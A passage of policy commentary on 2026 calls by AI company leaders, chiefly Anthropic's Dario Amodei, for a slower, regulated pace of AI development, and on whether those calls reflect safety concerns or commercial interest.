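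*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. For a model this capable, the 2026 policy calls for stronger monitoring, security research and outside review, but not automatically for a pause.

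Anthropic then paused anyway, at least in part. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Because the company had dropped the promise, it could decide for itself whether to pause and for how long.

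### Developers ask for a slower pace

Amodei had first called for slower development on 12 September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he did so a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that four leading developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

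Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies with much the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of development, in particular to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Amodei still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

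There is good evidence that the companies meant this as a safety measure. They had already made sacrifices, including OpenAI's extra computing and Anthropic's withheld releases. Binding rules are also the obvious answer to the problem Anthropic described in February, since a company that cannot slow down alone has a reason to want everyone slowed down. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that, by its own logic, Anthropic had to push harder for regulation, and by November it was doing so.

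The proposals also suited Anthropic. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not. Export controls hold back Chinese developers, and large companies can afford audits and monitoring more easily than small ones, although Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei also believes that Anthropic can raise standards more effectively when it leads the field, so his concern for safety is hard to separate from the company's commercial interest.

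A developer's support for rules it already follows is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its response to a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence. A regulator might, for example, order it to hold back its best model while a competitor's stayed on sale. Its willingness to let a government choose the evaluators and publish their findings would also be informative. If governments failed to act, it would matter whether the company kept its own restrictions once it began losing customers because of them.

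Neither motive fits well with the idea that governments were rewarding companies for lighter safeguards. A company that expected such a reward would have had little reason to ask for binding rules, unless it thought its rivals were receiving the reward instead. The chief executives complained about a race between companies, which governments had done too little to slow.
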